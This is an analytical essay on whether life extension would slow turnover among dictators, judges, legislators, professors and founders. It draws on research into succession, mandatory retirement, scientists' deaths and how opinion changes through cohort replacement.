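Most dictators refuse to name an heir, because a successor with official backing can gather supporters and take over early. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz give examples of the trouble that follows when a ruler tries. Many observers think that Hosni Mubarak's plan to hand Egypt to his son Gamal caused the unrest among the elite that helped bring him down in 2011. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing his wife, Grace, to succeed him. Being the heir is dangerous too. One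 of Mao Zedong's intended successors, Liu Shaoqi, died in prison, and another, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash.

A ruler who didn't age would avoid one common cause of revolt, because he would never need to name an heir. But ambitious people below him would know they could never inherit power. Today, a deputy of 55 who serves a dictator of 80 has good reason to wait. If both could expect to live to 160 and the ruler had no plans to retire, the deputy would have to take power by force or give up on it. Sandberg expects much the same, because would-be dictators in the inner circle eventually get "fed up on waiting".

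Some autocracies avoid the problem by having their leaders step down before they die. Former rulers can restrain the new one because they still have friends throughout the government and can rally officials against him. They do this more by limiting whom he can appoint and dismiss than through formal rules. An incumbent's personal power tends to grow after his most influential predecessor dies. Lee Kuan Yew, who stepped down as prime minister of Singapore in 1990, warned in 1988 that he would get up even from his sickbed or his grave if he felt that something was going wrong.

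Life extension would make this kind of restraint much stronger. If a ruling party changed its leader every ten years, and each leader retired at 65 and lived to 160, nine or ten former leaders would be alive at any time. That would make one-man rule harder to establish, but it could also leave the country under a committee of very old men whom nobody had chosen or could dismiss.

The arrangement can also collapse. Nursultan Nazarbayev gave up the presidency of Kazakhstan in 2019 after 29 years but kept real power as chairman of the Security Council. In January 2022, during mass protests, his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, forced him out of that post and arrested several of his allies. Other dictators considering retirement will have noticed, and a ruler who fears his successor has one more reason to stay in office for as long as medicine allows.

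### What a ruler's death changes

Longer reigns matter less if a dictator's death changes little. One reader replied to Howard that kings died too, and monarchies sometimes lasted for generations without giving their subjects liberty. Modern dictatorships also often outlast their rulers. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in September 2016 after 25 years in charge, power passed smoothly to his prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, although the constitution put someone else next in line.

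Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, found that this was typical. They examined all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012, and compared what followed with the aftermath of other exits, such as coups, revolts and term limits. Their own summary, Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, gives the results:

| | Ruler died in office | Ruler left in another way |
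|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the same year | 6% | 32% |
| Average time in power | 16 years | 7 years |

By these figures, about ten of the 79 regimes fell within a year of the ruler's death. Of those, 70% gave way to a new dictatorship and 30%, or about three, to democracy. Personalist regimes collapsed in 22% of cases and regimes with a strong party or army in 6%. Most regimes survive because a ruler who dies in office leaves behind people who chose to support him and who stand to lose their privileges if they quarrel.

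The comparison makes a ruler's death look less dangerous to his regime than it is. Many of the other exits were coups and revolts, which often aim to overthrow the regime along with the ruler, so naturally fewer of those regimes survived. To judge the effect of life extension, we would have to compare the years after a ruler's death with what would have happened if he had lived. A 13% chance that the regime falls within a year of his death may be higher than the usual yearly risk for a dictatorship whose leader has ruled for 16 years.

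A regime can also survive its leader's death and still change substantially. Within three years of Stalin's death, Khrushchev had denounced him, reversed major policies and released prisoners, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Does Decapitation Work for Regime Change?* Mao died in 1976, and within a few years Deng Xiaoping was opening China's economy under the same Communist Party. Both cases count as regime survival in a table like the one above.

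Caplan's *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) argues that an ageless Stalin would be dangerous because succession was the main source of ideological change in communist states. When a party punishes dissent, hardly anyone below the top can question its doctrine, so a change of doctrine has to wait for a new leader. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, came to power after Brezhnev died of natural causes in 1982, as did the two sick old men who followed him. Succession can also make things worse, as it did when Stalin rose after Lenin fell ill and died, but it gives a country a chance to change course that might never come under an ageless ruler.

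Kuruc and Manley, in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, think the worry about dictators is misguided. They cite evidence that a ruler's natural death almost never brings democracy. They also estimate that 20 more years of healthy life would raise income per person by at least 50%. Because richer countries tend to become freer, they argue that life extension should do more to advance liberty than dictators' longer lives would do to hinder it.

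The problem with this reply is that economic growth seems to depend on leaders dying before it can bring democracy. Treisman (2012) found that rising income leads to more democratic government, but usually only after 10 to 20 years, because the change tends to come once the incumbent has left. Until then, faster growth makes the leader more likely to stay in power. Leaders grow more conservative the longer they hold office, and newer ones are more willing to risk reform. Treisman gives the example of Spain under Francisco Franco, who ruled from 1939 until he died of old age in 1975. Income per person quadrupled and the number of telephones rose from 295,000 to 7.8 million, yet the regime remained a brutal despotism. A few years after Franco's death, Spain ranked near the top in democracy ratings.

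According to Kuruc and Manley, a 2020 study by Sarah Hummel found a lasting link between a leader's death and liberalisation only in economically developed countries. They take this as a sign that growth is what matters. It supports Treisman's view at least as well, since the dictator's death did make a difference in developed countries. If both views are right, life extension would make dictatorships richer and readier for reform, but would also delay the deaths that usually trigger it.

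Deaths also change how well a country is run. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents after the Second World War. Leaders usually leave for reasons connected with the economy, so it is hard to tell whether a change of leader caused a change in growth or resulted from it. These deaths were much less likely to be related to the economy. Jones and Olken compared growth in the years before and after each death and found unusually large changes, some up and some down. The effect was strong in autocracies, especially those where no party or legislature constrained the leader, but they could not detect one in democracies. A leader one standard deviation better than average added about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth.

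Over a reign of normal length, the damage from that difference is serious but recoverable. A country that grows 1.5 points a year more slowly than it could ends up about 16% poorer than it would have been after 12 years and about 21% poorer after 16. Sandberg's average implies a lengthening of about that size, from 12 years to 16. After 50 years the country is about 53% poorer. Good autocrats would last longer too, and their countries would gain in the same way. But voters and rivals cannot reliably remove the bad ones, so a country under a bad ruler often has to wait for his natural death to get a chance at a better one.

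Some evidence suggests that ageless rulers would govern better than old ones do now. *No Country for Old Men*, a study of dictators in 116 countries, models a ruler who spreads his country's resources over the years he expects to govern. When age or political danger shortens that time, he takes more now and growth falls, and the data fit the model. Nyrup likewise links the rising age of dictators to lower growth, more repression and more international conflict. If the harm comes from having little time left, a rejuvenated ruler of 90 who expected to govern for another 70 years would have good reason to invest. But the harm may come from long tenure, as Treisman's finding about conservatism suggests, and then rejuvenation would make it worse. The two causes are hard to separate in records of mortal rulers, because nearly everyone who has governed for forty years is also close to death.

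## Would the same people keep the top jobs in democracies, universities and firms?

Most powerful people, such as judges, legislators, professors and company founders, can be replaced without a coup. They leave when their term expires, when voters or a board choose someone else, or when they retire or die. Life extension would affect only the last two, so it would matter most in posts that people leave only by retiring or dying.

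Life extension would hardly affect turnover in posts with a fixed term that nobody can renew. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has sixteen judges, who each serve a single term of at most 12 years, so at least one seat falls vacant every nine months on average, however long judges live. Posts subject to re-election are less protected, because voters can remove an ageless politician but may not choose to, and posts held for life have no protection.

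Suppose a court has nine members with life tenure, as the US Supreme Court does, and each serves for 27 years. A seat then falls vacant every 27/9 = 3 years. If judges lived to about 160 and served for 108 years, the gap would be 12 years.

| | Years served | Years between vacancies | Appointments by a president who serves eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 27 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Scenario A | 37 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
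| Scenario B | 108 | 12 | 0.7 |
| Scenario C | 1,000 | 111 | 0.07 |

Under scenario C, with a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death and no retirements, there would be a 41% chance that all nine judges were still on the court a century later. In that case, the presidents who held office before the treatment arrived would have determined the court's membership for generations. Under scenario B, judges would also have more control over who replaced them. A judge who wants a like-minded successor can already delay retirement until a sympathetic president takes office, and a judge with decades of healthy life left could wait through several unsympathetic presidents.

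### Legislators and the voters

Voters could remove a 150-year-old legislator as easily as a 50-year-old, but they rarely vote out incumbents of either party. In 2024, well over 90% of the US House members who sought re-election won. More members usually give up their seats than lose them. When the new Congress met in January 2025, the typical House member was in their late fifties and the typical senator was in their mid-sixties.

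If 5% of incumbents lost at each election, held every two years, and none left for any other reason, the average member would stay for 20 elections, or 40 years. In a safe district where the chance of defeat was 1%, the average would be 200 years. Few members come close to 40 years today, because they retire, die or leave to seek higher office. Life extension would make retirement and death less common, and it might also reduce departures for higher office, since senators and governors would stay longer too. Members in the safest seats would gain the most, as the most secure dictators would.

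Deaths in office are a small part of turnover, but they can matter when a majority is narrow. Three House Democrats aged 70 to 77 died between March and May 2025. The day after the third death, the House passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214.

A vacancy does not always bring in someone very different. John Dingell of Michigan served in Congress for 59 years, longer than anyone else. He won his seat after his father, who had held it, died in 1955, and his wife Debbie won it when he retired at 88. Longer lives would change less where a family, a party machine or a circle of donors already passes the seat on.

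### Professors who no longer had to retire

Sandberg, in whose model ageing shortens dictators' reigns by only four years, told Wiblin and Harris that life extension might have a much bigger effect in academia, because tenured posts are permanent and a professor who never aged could "hold on forever". The United States has already tested this in a mild form by ending mandatory retirement. Congress banned it for most workers in 1986 but let universities keep retiring professors at 70 until the end of 1993.

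*Did the Elimination of Mandatory Retirement Affect Faculty Retirement Flows?* (Ashenfelter and Card, 2001) found that before mandatory retirement ended, about 90% of professors still teaching at 70 left within two years. Afterwards, more than half were still teaching two years later. Experts had expected the change to make little difference. A 1991 National Academy of Sciences report pointed out that most professors retired well before 70 anyway.

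The effect of ending mandatory retirement took decades to build up. Ho, Mbonu and McDonough (2021), in *Mandatory Retirement and Age, Race, and Gender Diversity of University Faculties*, digitized the annual directories of US law professors from 1971 to 2017. The share aged over 70 stayed at about 1% until 1993 and reached 14% by 2017. At New York University's law school it was nearly a third. Of the professors who turned 70 after mandatory retirement ended, 39% kept working. By 2017 they had worked a total of 6,815 years past that age, equal to about 343 whole careers at the old average length.

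Professors who stayed on past 70 filled some of the places that newcomers would otherwise have had. When a law school's share of over-70s rose by 12 percentage points, roughly the national increase, it had 9.3% fewer junior professors, 6.0% fewer women and 7.9% fewer members of ethnic minorities. The older professors were mostly white men, while the pool of applicants was growing more diverse every year. This is a correlation within schools over time, so some other change at those schools could explain part of it. But schools with many and few over-70s had diversified at the same pace before 1994, and began to differ just as mandatory retirement ended.

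Science and engineering departments followed the same pattern. Some states banned mandatory retirement a few years before Congress did, so Ghaffarzadegan and Xu (2018), in *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering*, could compare universities that changed early with those that changed late. They estimate that the change cut hiring by 16–23% and accounts for about half of the rise in professors' average age between 1995 and 2010. Blau and Weinberg attribute most of the ageing of the scientific workforce to the large baby-boom generation growing older. Ghaffarzadegan and Xu find a bigger effect from ending mandatory retirement because they assume that a university has a limited number of posts, so each late retirement also keeps a young person out. That assumption seems better for permanent posts.

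The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how longer lives would affect hiring. New professors in these data are about 38 years old. If each stayed until age 70, a university of constant size would fill 1/32 of its posts every year, or 3.1%. If each stayed until 160, it would fill 0.8%. The drop would be smaller if universities grew, but still more than half. If they kept adding posts at 1.3% a year, as they did from 1995 to 2010, yearly hiring would fall from 3.8% of all posts to 1.6%.

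### What happens to a field when its star dies

Fewer vacancies would matter more if established scientists resisted new ideas. The physicist Max Planck thought they did, and wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim by examining what happened to fields of biomedical research after their leading figures died.

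The three economists identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. For each paper that one of these scientists had led in the last five years of life, a search algorithm found the papers closest to it in topic. The economists treated each cluster as a small field, which gave them 3,076 fields. They matched these with 31,142 fields whose eminent scientists were of similar age and standing but still alive. They measured the effect of a death as the change in output in the dead scientist's fields minus the change in the matched fields over the same years.

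After a death, the star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the field, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Total output barely moved at first, though within five years the newcomers had made up for the whole of the co-authors' decline. The increase was also concentrated in the papers that other scientists went on to cite most:

| How often other scientists cited the paper | Change in number of papers by people who had never worked with the star |
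|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| Top 25% to top 5% | +13% |
| Top 5% to top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The people who moved in came from other fields and were mostly not the star's old rivals. They worked on the central questions of the star's field and drew on newer research that researchers there had not been using.

The stars had rarely kept these people out deliberately. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award government research grants, and another three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a dominant figure. Newcomers' output rose by about 13% after the death of a more highly cited star, but by only about 4% after the death of a less cited one.

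These results do not show that science would gain if its leaders died sooner. The newcomers did not publish more overall, since they wrote these papers instead of others in their old fields. Azoulay and colleagues think that most stars did more to advance science than to hold it back, and that a gatekeeper may even help a young field by keeping it focused. Their index of disruption suggests that the new work added to earlier ideas without overturning them.

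Most of the effect came from star scientists who died relatively young, and it was small and uncertain for older ones. One possible reason is that older stars had already lost influence, so their fields had opened up before they died. If so, rejuvenation would delay this loss of influence as well as death, keeping a scientist of 90 as imposing as one of 60. The data can't confirm this, because they include no rejuvenated scientists.

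### Do long careers produce staler science?

Cui and colleagues reported in *Science* (2026) that among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of producing a highly "disruptive" paper fell steeply with age. Co-author Lingfei Wu told Pittwire (2026) that ageing scientists are "just creative differently", because they know more and so tend to recombine existing ideas. Another co-author, James Evans, also blames the audience, comparing famous scientists to ageing musicians whose fans want only the old hits (University of Chicago, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*).

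The result depends on an index that counts how later papers cite a given paper:

D = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here n₁ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, n₂ the number that cite both, and n₃ the number that cite only the references. A high score is supposed to mean that the paper has replaced what came before it. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that a paper can score 0.33 with only three citations. They also found that Iraq and Nigeria rank as the most disruptive countries in the study's own data, with more than 55% of their papers scoring above zero, compared with 27% of China's. Scientists in all three countries have careers of about the same average length. The index seems to measure citation habits at least as much as new ideas.

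Cui and colleagues also argued that the end of mandatory retirement made American science rely more on older literature, but the evidence for this is weak. Compared with British papers, American ones came to cite work about 0.3 years older, a difference that was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999. Park Jonghwa, a biomedical engineer quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Why Do Older Scientists Become More Conservative?*, says that disruptive researchers may instead leave academia early while conventional ones remain. The evidence that late retirement blocks young scientists is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes research less original.

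### Founders and chief executives

A hired chief executive resembles an elected politician, because the board can dismiss them at any time. Longer lives would let successful chief executives stay on but would not protect failing ones. A founder who controls most of the votes is closer to a judge with life tenure. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him. Warren Buffett ran Berkshire Hathaway for about six decades and stepped down as chief executive only at the end of 2025, at 95.

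Unlike judges, founders can lose their positions to competition. If a company had a 3% chance each year of failing or being bought by a rival, even an ageless founder could run it for at most about 33 years on average. Azoulay and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to research in companies, where the market helps determine which ideas survive. The worry is greatest for founders whose companies have few serious competitors and whose fortunes would keep compounding while they stayed in charge.

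### Would term limits on jobs work?

Sandberg thinks the solution is "rather simple". In his data, leaders of democracies generally leave after one or two terms. He suggests extending the principle to other work, perhaps by not letting anyone hold the same job for more than a century.

A 100-year term limit would shorten the gap between vacancies on the nine-member court only from 12 years to 11 in scenario B. In scenario C it would cut the gap from 111 years to 11, but that is still nearly four times as long as the gap now. To keep one vacancy every three years, the limit would have to be 27 years, however long people lived.

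A mandatory retirement age would also have to stay fixed as lives got longer. Ho and colleagues simulated what would have happened if Congress had kept mandatory retirement but raised the age in step with life expectancy, to 71 in 1994, 72 in 2003 and 73 in 2009. Law schools would have gained only about half as many extra women and minority professors as they would have with the age fixed at 70. A limit on years in the post would also avoid the age discrimination that led Congress to abolish mandatory retirement, since a 27-year limit treats someone hired at 30 and someone hired at 130 alike.

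Cotton-Barratt likes the idea of term limits on jobs but doubts that societies would adopt them. Judging by presidential term limits, they would also be hard to keep. When Vladimir Putin reached his limit in 2008, he became prime minister, kept much of his power and returned to the presidency four years later. Bolivians voted in 2016 against letting Evo Morales run again, but the constitutional court allowed it the following year. El Salvador's legislature, which President Nayib Bukele's party controls, abolished presidential term limits in 2025. Professors and judges cannot rewrite a constitution, but they can lobby against limits on their jobs, and more voters in an older electorate would have long careers to protect.

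Even if everyone obeyed a term limit, the professional networks of the people it removed would remain. Azoulay and colleagues found that newcomers' output rose by about 14% after a prominent star's death in fields where few of the star's co-authors had sat on grant panels. It did not detectably rise in fields where more of them had. The economists treat this difference as suggestive, since the two groups of fields may differ in other ways. Unlike a star who died, a professor who reached a term limit could also go on advising the panel and recommending former students.

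Term limits also remove experienced people. California and Michigan once limited state legislators to six years in the lower house and eight in the upper one, and critics complained that members had to leave just as they were learning the job. Voters in both states later changed the limit to a total of 12 years, all of which a member can spend in one house. The 20.7% fall in output among dead stars' co-authors also suggests how much can be lost with one person. A term limit should do less harm than a death, because the expert can still teach, collaborate and work elsewhere. Loss of experience is also a weak argument against a 27-year limit, because most people have learned whatever the job can teach them by then.

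### Would people leave of their own accord?

Term limits might be unnecessary if healthy people got bored with their jobs and left. Someone who expected to live to 160 would have time to retrain at 60 and again at 100, and few people would want the same job for a century.

Turnover would be much higher if even a small share of people chose to leave their jobs each year. Suppose each judge on the nine-member court had a 2% chance each year of leaving to do something else. In scenario C, the average judge would serve for 1 / (0.02 + 0.001), or about 48 years, and a seat would fall vacant about every five years instead of every 111.

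Scientists who keep entering new fields seem to stay inventive. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly scientists enter new fields as they publish more, with the formula F ~ N^β, where N is a scientist's number of papers and F is the number of fields they cover. A high β means that the scientist keeps moving into new fields. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology, computer science and philosophy, has a β of 0.72, while a physicist who stayed within a few specialties has a β of 0.23. Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the quarter who moved most were about as likely to write disruptive papers late in their careers as the quarter who moved least were at the start of theirs.

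This finding relies on the disputed disruption index, and scientists who switch fields may have been more original to begin with. They also publish fewer papers and have become rarer since 1900 in all ten disciplines studied, which suggests that universities do not reward them. More importantly, a professor who moves from physics to biology may bring new ideas but usually keeps a permanent post, so the move does not create a vacancy for anyone else.

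The people with the best jobs have the least reason to give them up. HR Dive reports that Larson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, realized that every year he kept his post was a year in which a young person could not start a career there. "I felt selfish," he said. But 39% of law professors worked past 70, and money seems to influence their decisions more than conscience. In 2017, 16.1% of professors at private law schools were over 70, compared with 10.7% at public ones, where pensions typically gave them less reason to delay retirement. Universities that wanted long-lived professors to start second careers could pay them to leave, but a judge or a founder with a majority of the votes would be much harder to buy out.

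## Do societies change because people change their minds or because people die?

Keeping the same professors, judges and legislators in place for a century would matter less if they kept changing their minds, but the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama doubts that they would. He made the case in "Against Life Extension", an article in the online magazine Persuasion, and told the podcaster Walker in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, "If you didn't have generational turnover, you'd never have social change." He accepts that everyone has good reason to want a longer life, but objects that society as a whole would be worse off, much as a whole city suffers from traffic when each person has good reason to drive.

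Fukuyama's social argument doesn't depend on his further claim that people die for a good evolutionary reason. Most biologists think instead that ageing evolved because natural selection does little to remove defects that appear late in life.

In 1928 the sociologist Karl Mannheim asked his readers to imagine a society in which one generation lived forever and none followed it. That society would lack what he called "fresh contact", which happens when young people meet an inherited culture for the first time and keep only part of it. The demographer Norman Ryder wrote in 1965 that a society of immortals would resemble a stagnant pond. He thought new people made up for the limited flexibility of existing members.

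A cohort is a group of people born at about the same time. Cohort replacement is the change in a society's average opinion that happens because older people die and younger people take their place. Fukuyama in effect claims that nearly all social change is cohort replacement. We can check this with surveys that have used the same questions for decades.

### Splitting a change of opinion into parts

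Keskintürk (2026), in *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change*, explains the usual method. A society's average opinion is each cohort's opinion multiplied by its share of the population, all added together. The average can therefore move because the shares change, because opinions within the cohorts change, or because both happen at once:

total change = C + W + R

- C, replacement, is the change in each cohort's share times its old opinion.
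- W, within-cohort change, is each cohort's old share times the change in its opinion.
- R, the interaction, is the change in share times the change in opinion.

Take a society with only two cohorts, surveyed twice, some decades apart, about a proposed law:

| | Share of adults, first survey | Share, second survey | Support, first survey | Support, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older cohort | 60% | 30% | 30% | 35% |
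| Younger cohort | 40% | 70% | 60% | 70% |

Average support rises from 42% to 59.5%, or 17.5 points. Replacement contributes −0.3 × 30 + 0.3 × 60 = 9 points. Changed minds contribute 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points, and the interaction between the two adds the other 1.5.

If people live longer, so that the older cohort still makes up 45% of adults at the second survey, replacement and the interaction both halve, and support rises by 12.25 points instead of 17.5. If the cohorts' shares didn't change at all, support would still rise by 7 points. Life extension slows only the part of the change that depends on turnover, so it has a larger effect on issues where that part is larger.

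Keskintürk applies the method to American support for laws against interracial marriage, which fell from 36.7% in the early 1970s to 16.4% in the early 1990s. The figures below are in percentage points, and the total differs from the sum of the two parts by a small interaction.

| Period | Total fall | From replacement | From changed minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to late 1970s | 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
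| Late 1970s to early 1980s | 4.7 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Early to late 1980s | 4.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Late 1980s to early 1990s | 6.9 | 2.5 | 4.3 |

Over the whole period, replacement accounts for about 11 points of the fall and changed minds for about 9. With half the turnover and the same changes of mind, support would have fallen by about 15 points instead of 20. Slower turnover would have meaningfully delayed change on an important moral question, but most of the change would still have happened.

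The method assumes that people's opinions don't affect how likely they are to die or to answer the survey. It also can't show why a cohort changed, because it counts the effects of both aging and shared events as within-cohort change.

### How often adults change their minds for good

A cohort's average can stay level while its members change their minds in opposite directions, so it's better to interview the same people repeatedly. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) studied answers to 183 questions on politics, race, religion, family and social life from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey interviewed three groups of people three times each, at two-year intervals.

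They had to separate lasting changes from wobbles, since people often give a different answer one year and go back to their old one later. If changes last, someone's latest answer is the best guide to the next one. If people have fixed views and wobble around them, their last two answers are equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey therefore fitted

predicted third answer = α + φβ × (second answer) + (1 − φ)β × (first answer),

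where β measures how predictable the answers are overall and α is a constant. Fixed views give a φ of 0.5, and lasting changes push φ towards 1.

One question asked whether a woman pregnant by rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them were only fluctuating around a stable opinion, about half (129) would give the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change. This question still showed more lasting change than three quarters of the others.

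Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on about 40% of the questions. On most of the rest, under 1% of people changed their views for good, and the share never exceeded 5% on any question. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, then analysed the three groups separately with a different statistical model, which gave 536 cases. Fixed views fitted the data better in 71% of cases, lasting change fitted better in 16%, and the rest were unclear.

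These results favour Fukuyama, but less than they seem to, because four years is a short time. If 1% of adults changed their minds for good every two years, and everyone was equally likely to be among them, 27% would do so between the ages of 18 and 80, and 51% between 18 and 160. Many of these changes would be in opposite directions and cancel out in the average, but a longer life gives rare changes more time to happen.

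Longer studies find more change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used six long-running panels to reconcile the short surveys with evidence that people's attitudes change after major life events. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, say that paper found real change in adulthood, though it was small compared with the lasting differences between people. *Adult belief change* (2025), which introduces a special issue of the journal Political Psychology, goes further, reporting robust evidence that beliefs change well into adulthood.

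*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes part of the disagreement to researchers testing whether adults change but neglecting how much. For life extension, how much adults change matters more than whether they do, because a society could keep changing through small individual shifts if most people shifted in the same direction.

### Issues on which people of all ages moved

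Attitudes to gay rights are the clearest exception to settled opinion. All six questions on the subject in Kiley and Vaisey's survey showed lasting change, including the one on same-sex marriage. During those years, Barack Obama, other Democratic leaders and some Republican leaders came out in favour of same-sex marriage, so Americans heard a great deal about it from people they trusted. Attitudes also changed in other countries. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey compared 56 survey questions in eight countries between 1981 and 2020 and found that attitudes to homosexuality had changed the most consistently.

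Support for legal marijuana rose over the same years, and Kiley and Vaisey attribute that rise mainly to cohort replacement. Simple arithmetic suggests they are wrong. *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data* (Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey, 2025) reports that support was roughly 35% in 2006 and had reached nearly 60% in under ten years. If adults were spread evenly between 18 and 80, only about 16% of them would be replaced in ten years. Even if everyone who died had opposed legalisation and everyone who came of age had favoured it, replacement could explain at most about two thirds of the rise.

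Kiley and Vaisey's model could easily miss a change of mind shared by a whole population. When everyone's views shift in the same direction by a similar amount, the constant α absorbs the shift and φ stays near 0.5. They acknowledge this limit, and their later model did find lasting change in views on marijuana in at least one group. The panels therefore understate the kind of change that a long-lived society would need most.

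Keskintürk and colleagues show that even good panel data leave many questions unanswered. The marijuana figures could come from many people becoming slightly more supportive of legalisation or from a few switching sides completely. An ageless society might keep changing in the first case, but in the second it might run out of people willing to switch.

### Which opinions depend on replacement

In Vaisey and Kiley's results, opinions are most settled on social trust, gender roles and civil liberties, such as whether an atheist or a communist should be allowed to speak in public. The assumption that people's views are fixed fitted best in 91%, 89% and 86% of these cases, respectively. Habits change more readily. Half of the cases on religious behaviour, such as churchgoing, showed lasting change, as did 41% of those on social behaviour. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there,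 which makes it easier to keep going.

Opinion on subjects that people find hard to talk about also seems to depend more on generational replacement. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey had people rate how sensitive each survey question was, then compared predictions based only on a person's year of birth with predictions that also let each cohort's opinion drift over time. On sensitive questions, the year of birth alone did nearly as well. The researchers suggest that beliefs on such subjects may be central to how people see the world, and that people who avoid a subject rarely hear anything that would change their minds.

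Downey (2026) found that Americans' views on the right to die have changed little since 1990 except through generational replacement. Support has fallen somewhat, however, in the case of someone who is simply tired of living. By contrast, support for letting home sellers discriminate by race fell from about 65% in 1973 to under 20% in 2024, according to Downey's *You Would Choose Now*, and both generational replacement and people changing their minds probably contributed.

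Gay rights were once a sensitive subject too, yet people of all ages changed their minds, perhaps because leaders, films and court cases made the subject impossible to avoid. If so, a long-lived society could speed up change on other sensitive questions by arguing about them openly, though nobody has tested this.

*Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* (Sobchuk and Beheim, 2025) used a similar method to trace the topics of more than 23,000 English-language novels. Topics changed more through turnover among authors than through individual authors changing what they wrote about, and the arrival of new authors had a larger effect than the departure of old ones. Life extension would keep old authors writing but need not keep new ones out. If novels are typical, a long-lived society that kept having children would keep more of its capacity for change than one that had very few.

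### An ageing brain or a long memory?

Everyone in these studies gained experience as their body aged, so the studies can't easily separate the effects of experience from those of aging. The difference matters for life extension because if old people's views become fixed as their brains decline, rejuvenation should make those views more open to change. If views become fixed because people have already seen a lot, or have a position to protect, treatment would leave the cause in place and give it more time to act.

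The immune system raises a similar question. It responds less well to new infections with age, partly because it deteriorates and partly because it has already adapted to earlier infections. A treatment might repair the deterioration without erasing the adaptation. People also learn some things less easily at 25 than at 15, so a treatment that restored an old man's brain to its condition at 25 would not restore all the learning ability he had at 15. This matters if, as one theory holds, people form their outlook in a "sensitive window" early in life and are much harder to influence afterward. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) describes this theory and the dispute over it.

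Some evidence does suggest that the aging of the brain makes people less open to new experiences. In 2006 Brent Roberts and colleagues pooled 92 samples of people whose personalities researchers had measured repeatedly, and found that openness to experience rises in adolescence and falls in old age. In 2012 Joshua Jackson and colleagues reported that 16 weeks of reasoning exercises and puzzles made older adults more open than a similar group on a waiting list. Restoring the brain might have a larger effect. But openness here means curiosity and imagination, and someone can enjoy new music or difficult puzzles without changing their mind about abortion.

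Differences between generations also complicate comparisons of young and old. *Shifting Social Dispositions, Stable Prosocial Traits* (2026) separates the effects of age, year of birth and period in personality data from 2001 to 2022. It finds that Generation Z is more inward-looking and risk-averse than millennials, so young people aren't necessarily adventurous.

The evidence that views settle through experience is stronger than the evidence for brain ageing, mainly because views settle so early. On several of Kiley and Vaisey's questions, including general trust and where people place themselves between left and right, signs of lasting change disappeared after age 30. Most people have no noticeable mental decline until decades later, although some abilities, such as speed, begin to slip earlier. Restoring an 80-year-old's brain to its condition at 35 might therefore not make their opinions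 easier to change, since those had already settled by 35.

One explanation, proposed by Keskintürk (2026) in *Generational Imprinting*, is that when a new event raises a political question, older people already have many considerations in mind that compete with the new one, while young people have few. He tested this with three national surveys of white Americans from 2016 to 2024, before and after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020. Young people became much more hostile to the police, while older people changed less and for a shorter time. Almost all the young people whose views changed were Democrats or independents, so the event divided their generation instead of giving it a shared outlook.

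A simple model shows how far this effect could go. Suppose that a person's opinion is the average of everything they have seen since they were 15, with each year counting equally. The latest year makes up a tenth of that average at 25, a 45th at 60 and a 145th at 160. Rejuvenation would not change this, because the person would still remember the other 144 years. But people probably don't weigh the distant past so heavily. If only the latest 30 years counted, someone of 160 would change their mind as readily as someone of 45.

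Social position could also keep people from changing their views. A radical who becomes rich has more to lose if society changes, and a treatment that kept him healthy would let him hold his property for longer. But longer lives could also make people more likely to change their minds, by giving them time for more marriages, careers and moves between countries, after which adults seem most likely to revise their attitudes. An 82-year-old reader of Fukuyama's article in Persuasion wrote that he had grown steadily more liberal and wondered why younger voters seemed to be moving the other way. He is only one man, but his case is a reminder that we can learn little from an average about which people can change.

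### Slower decline as well as slower progress

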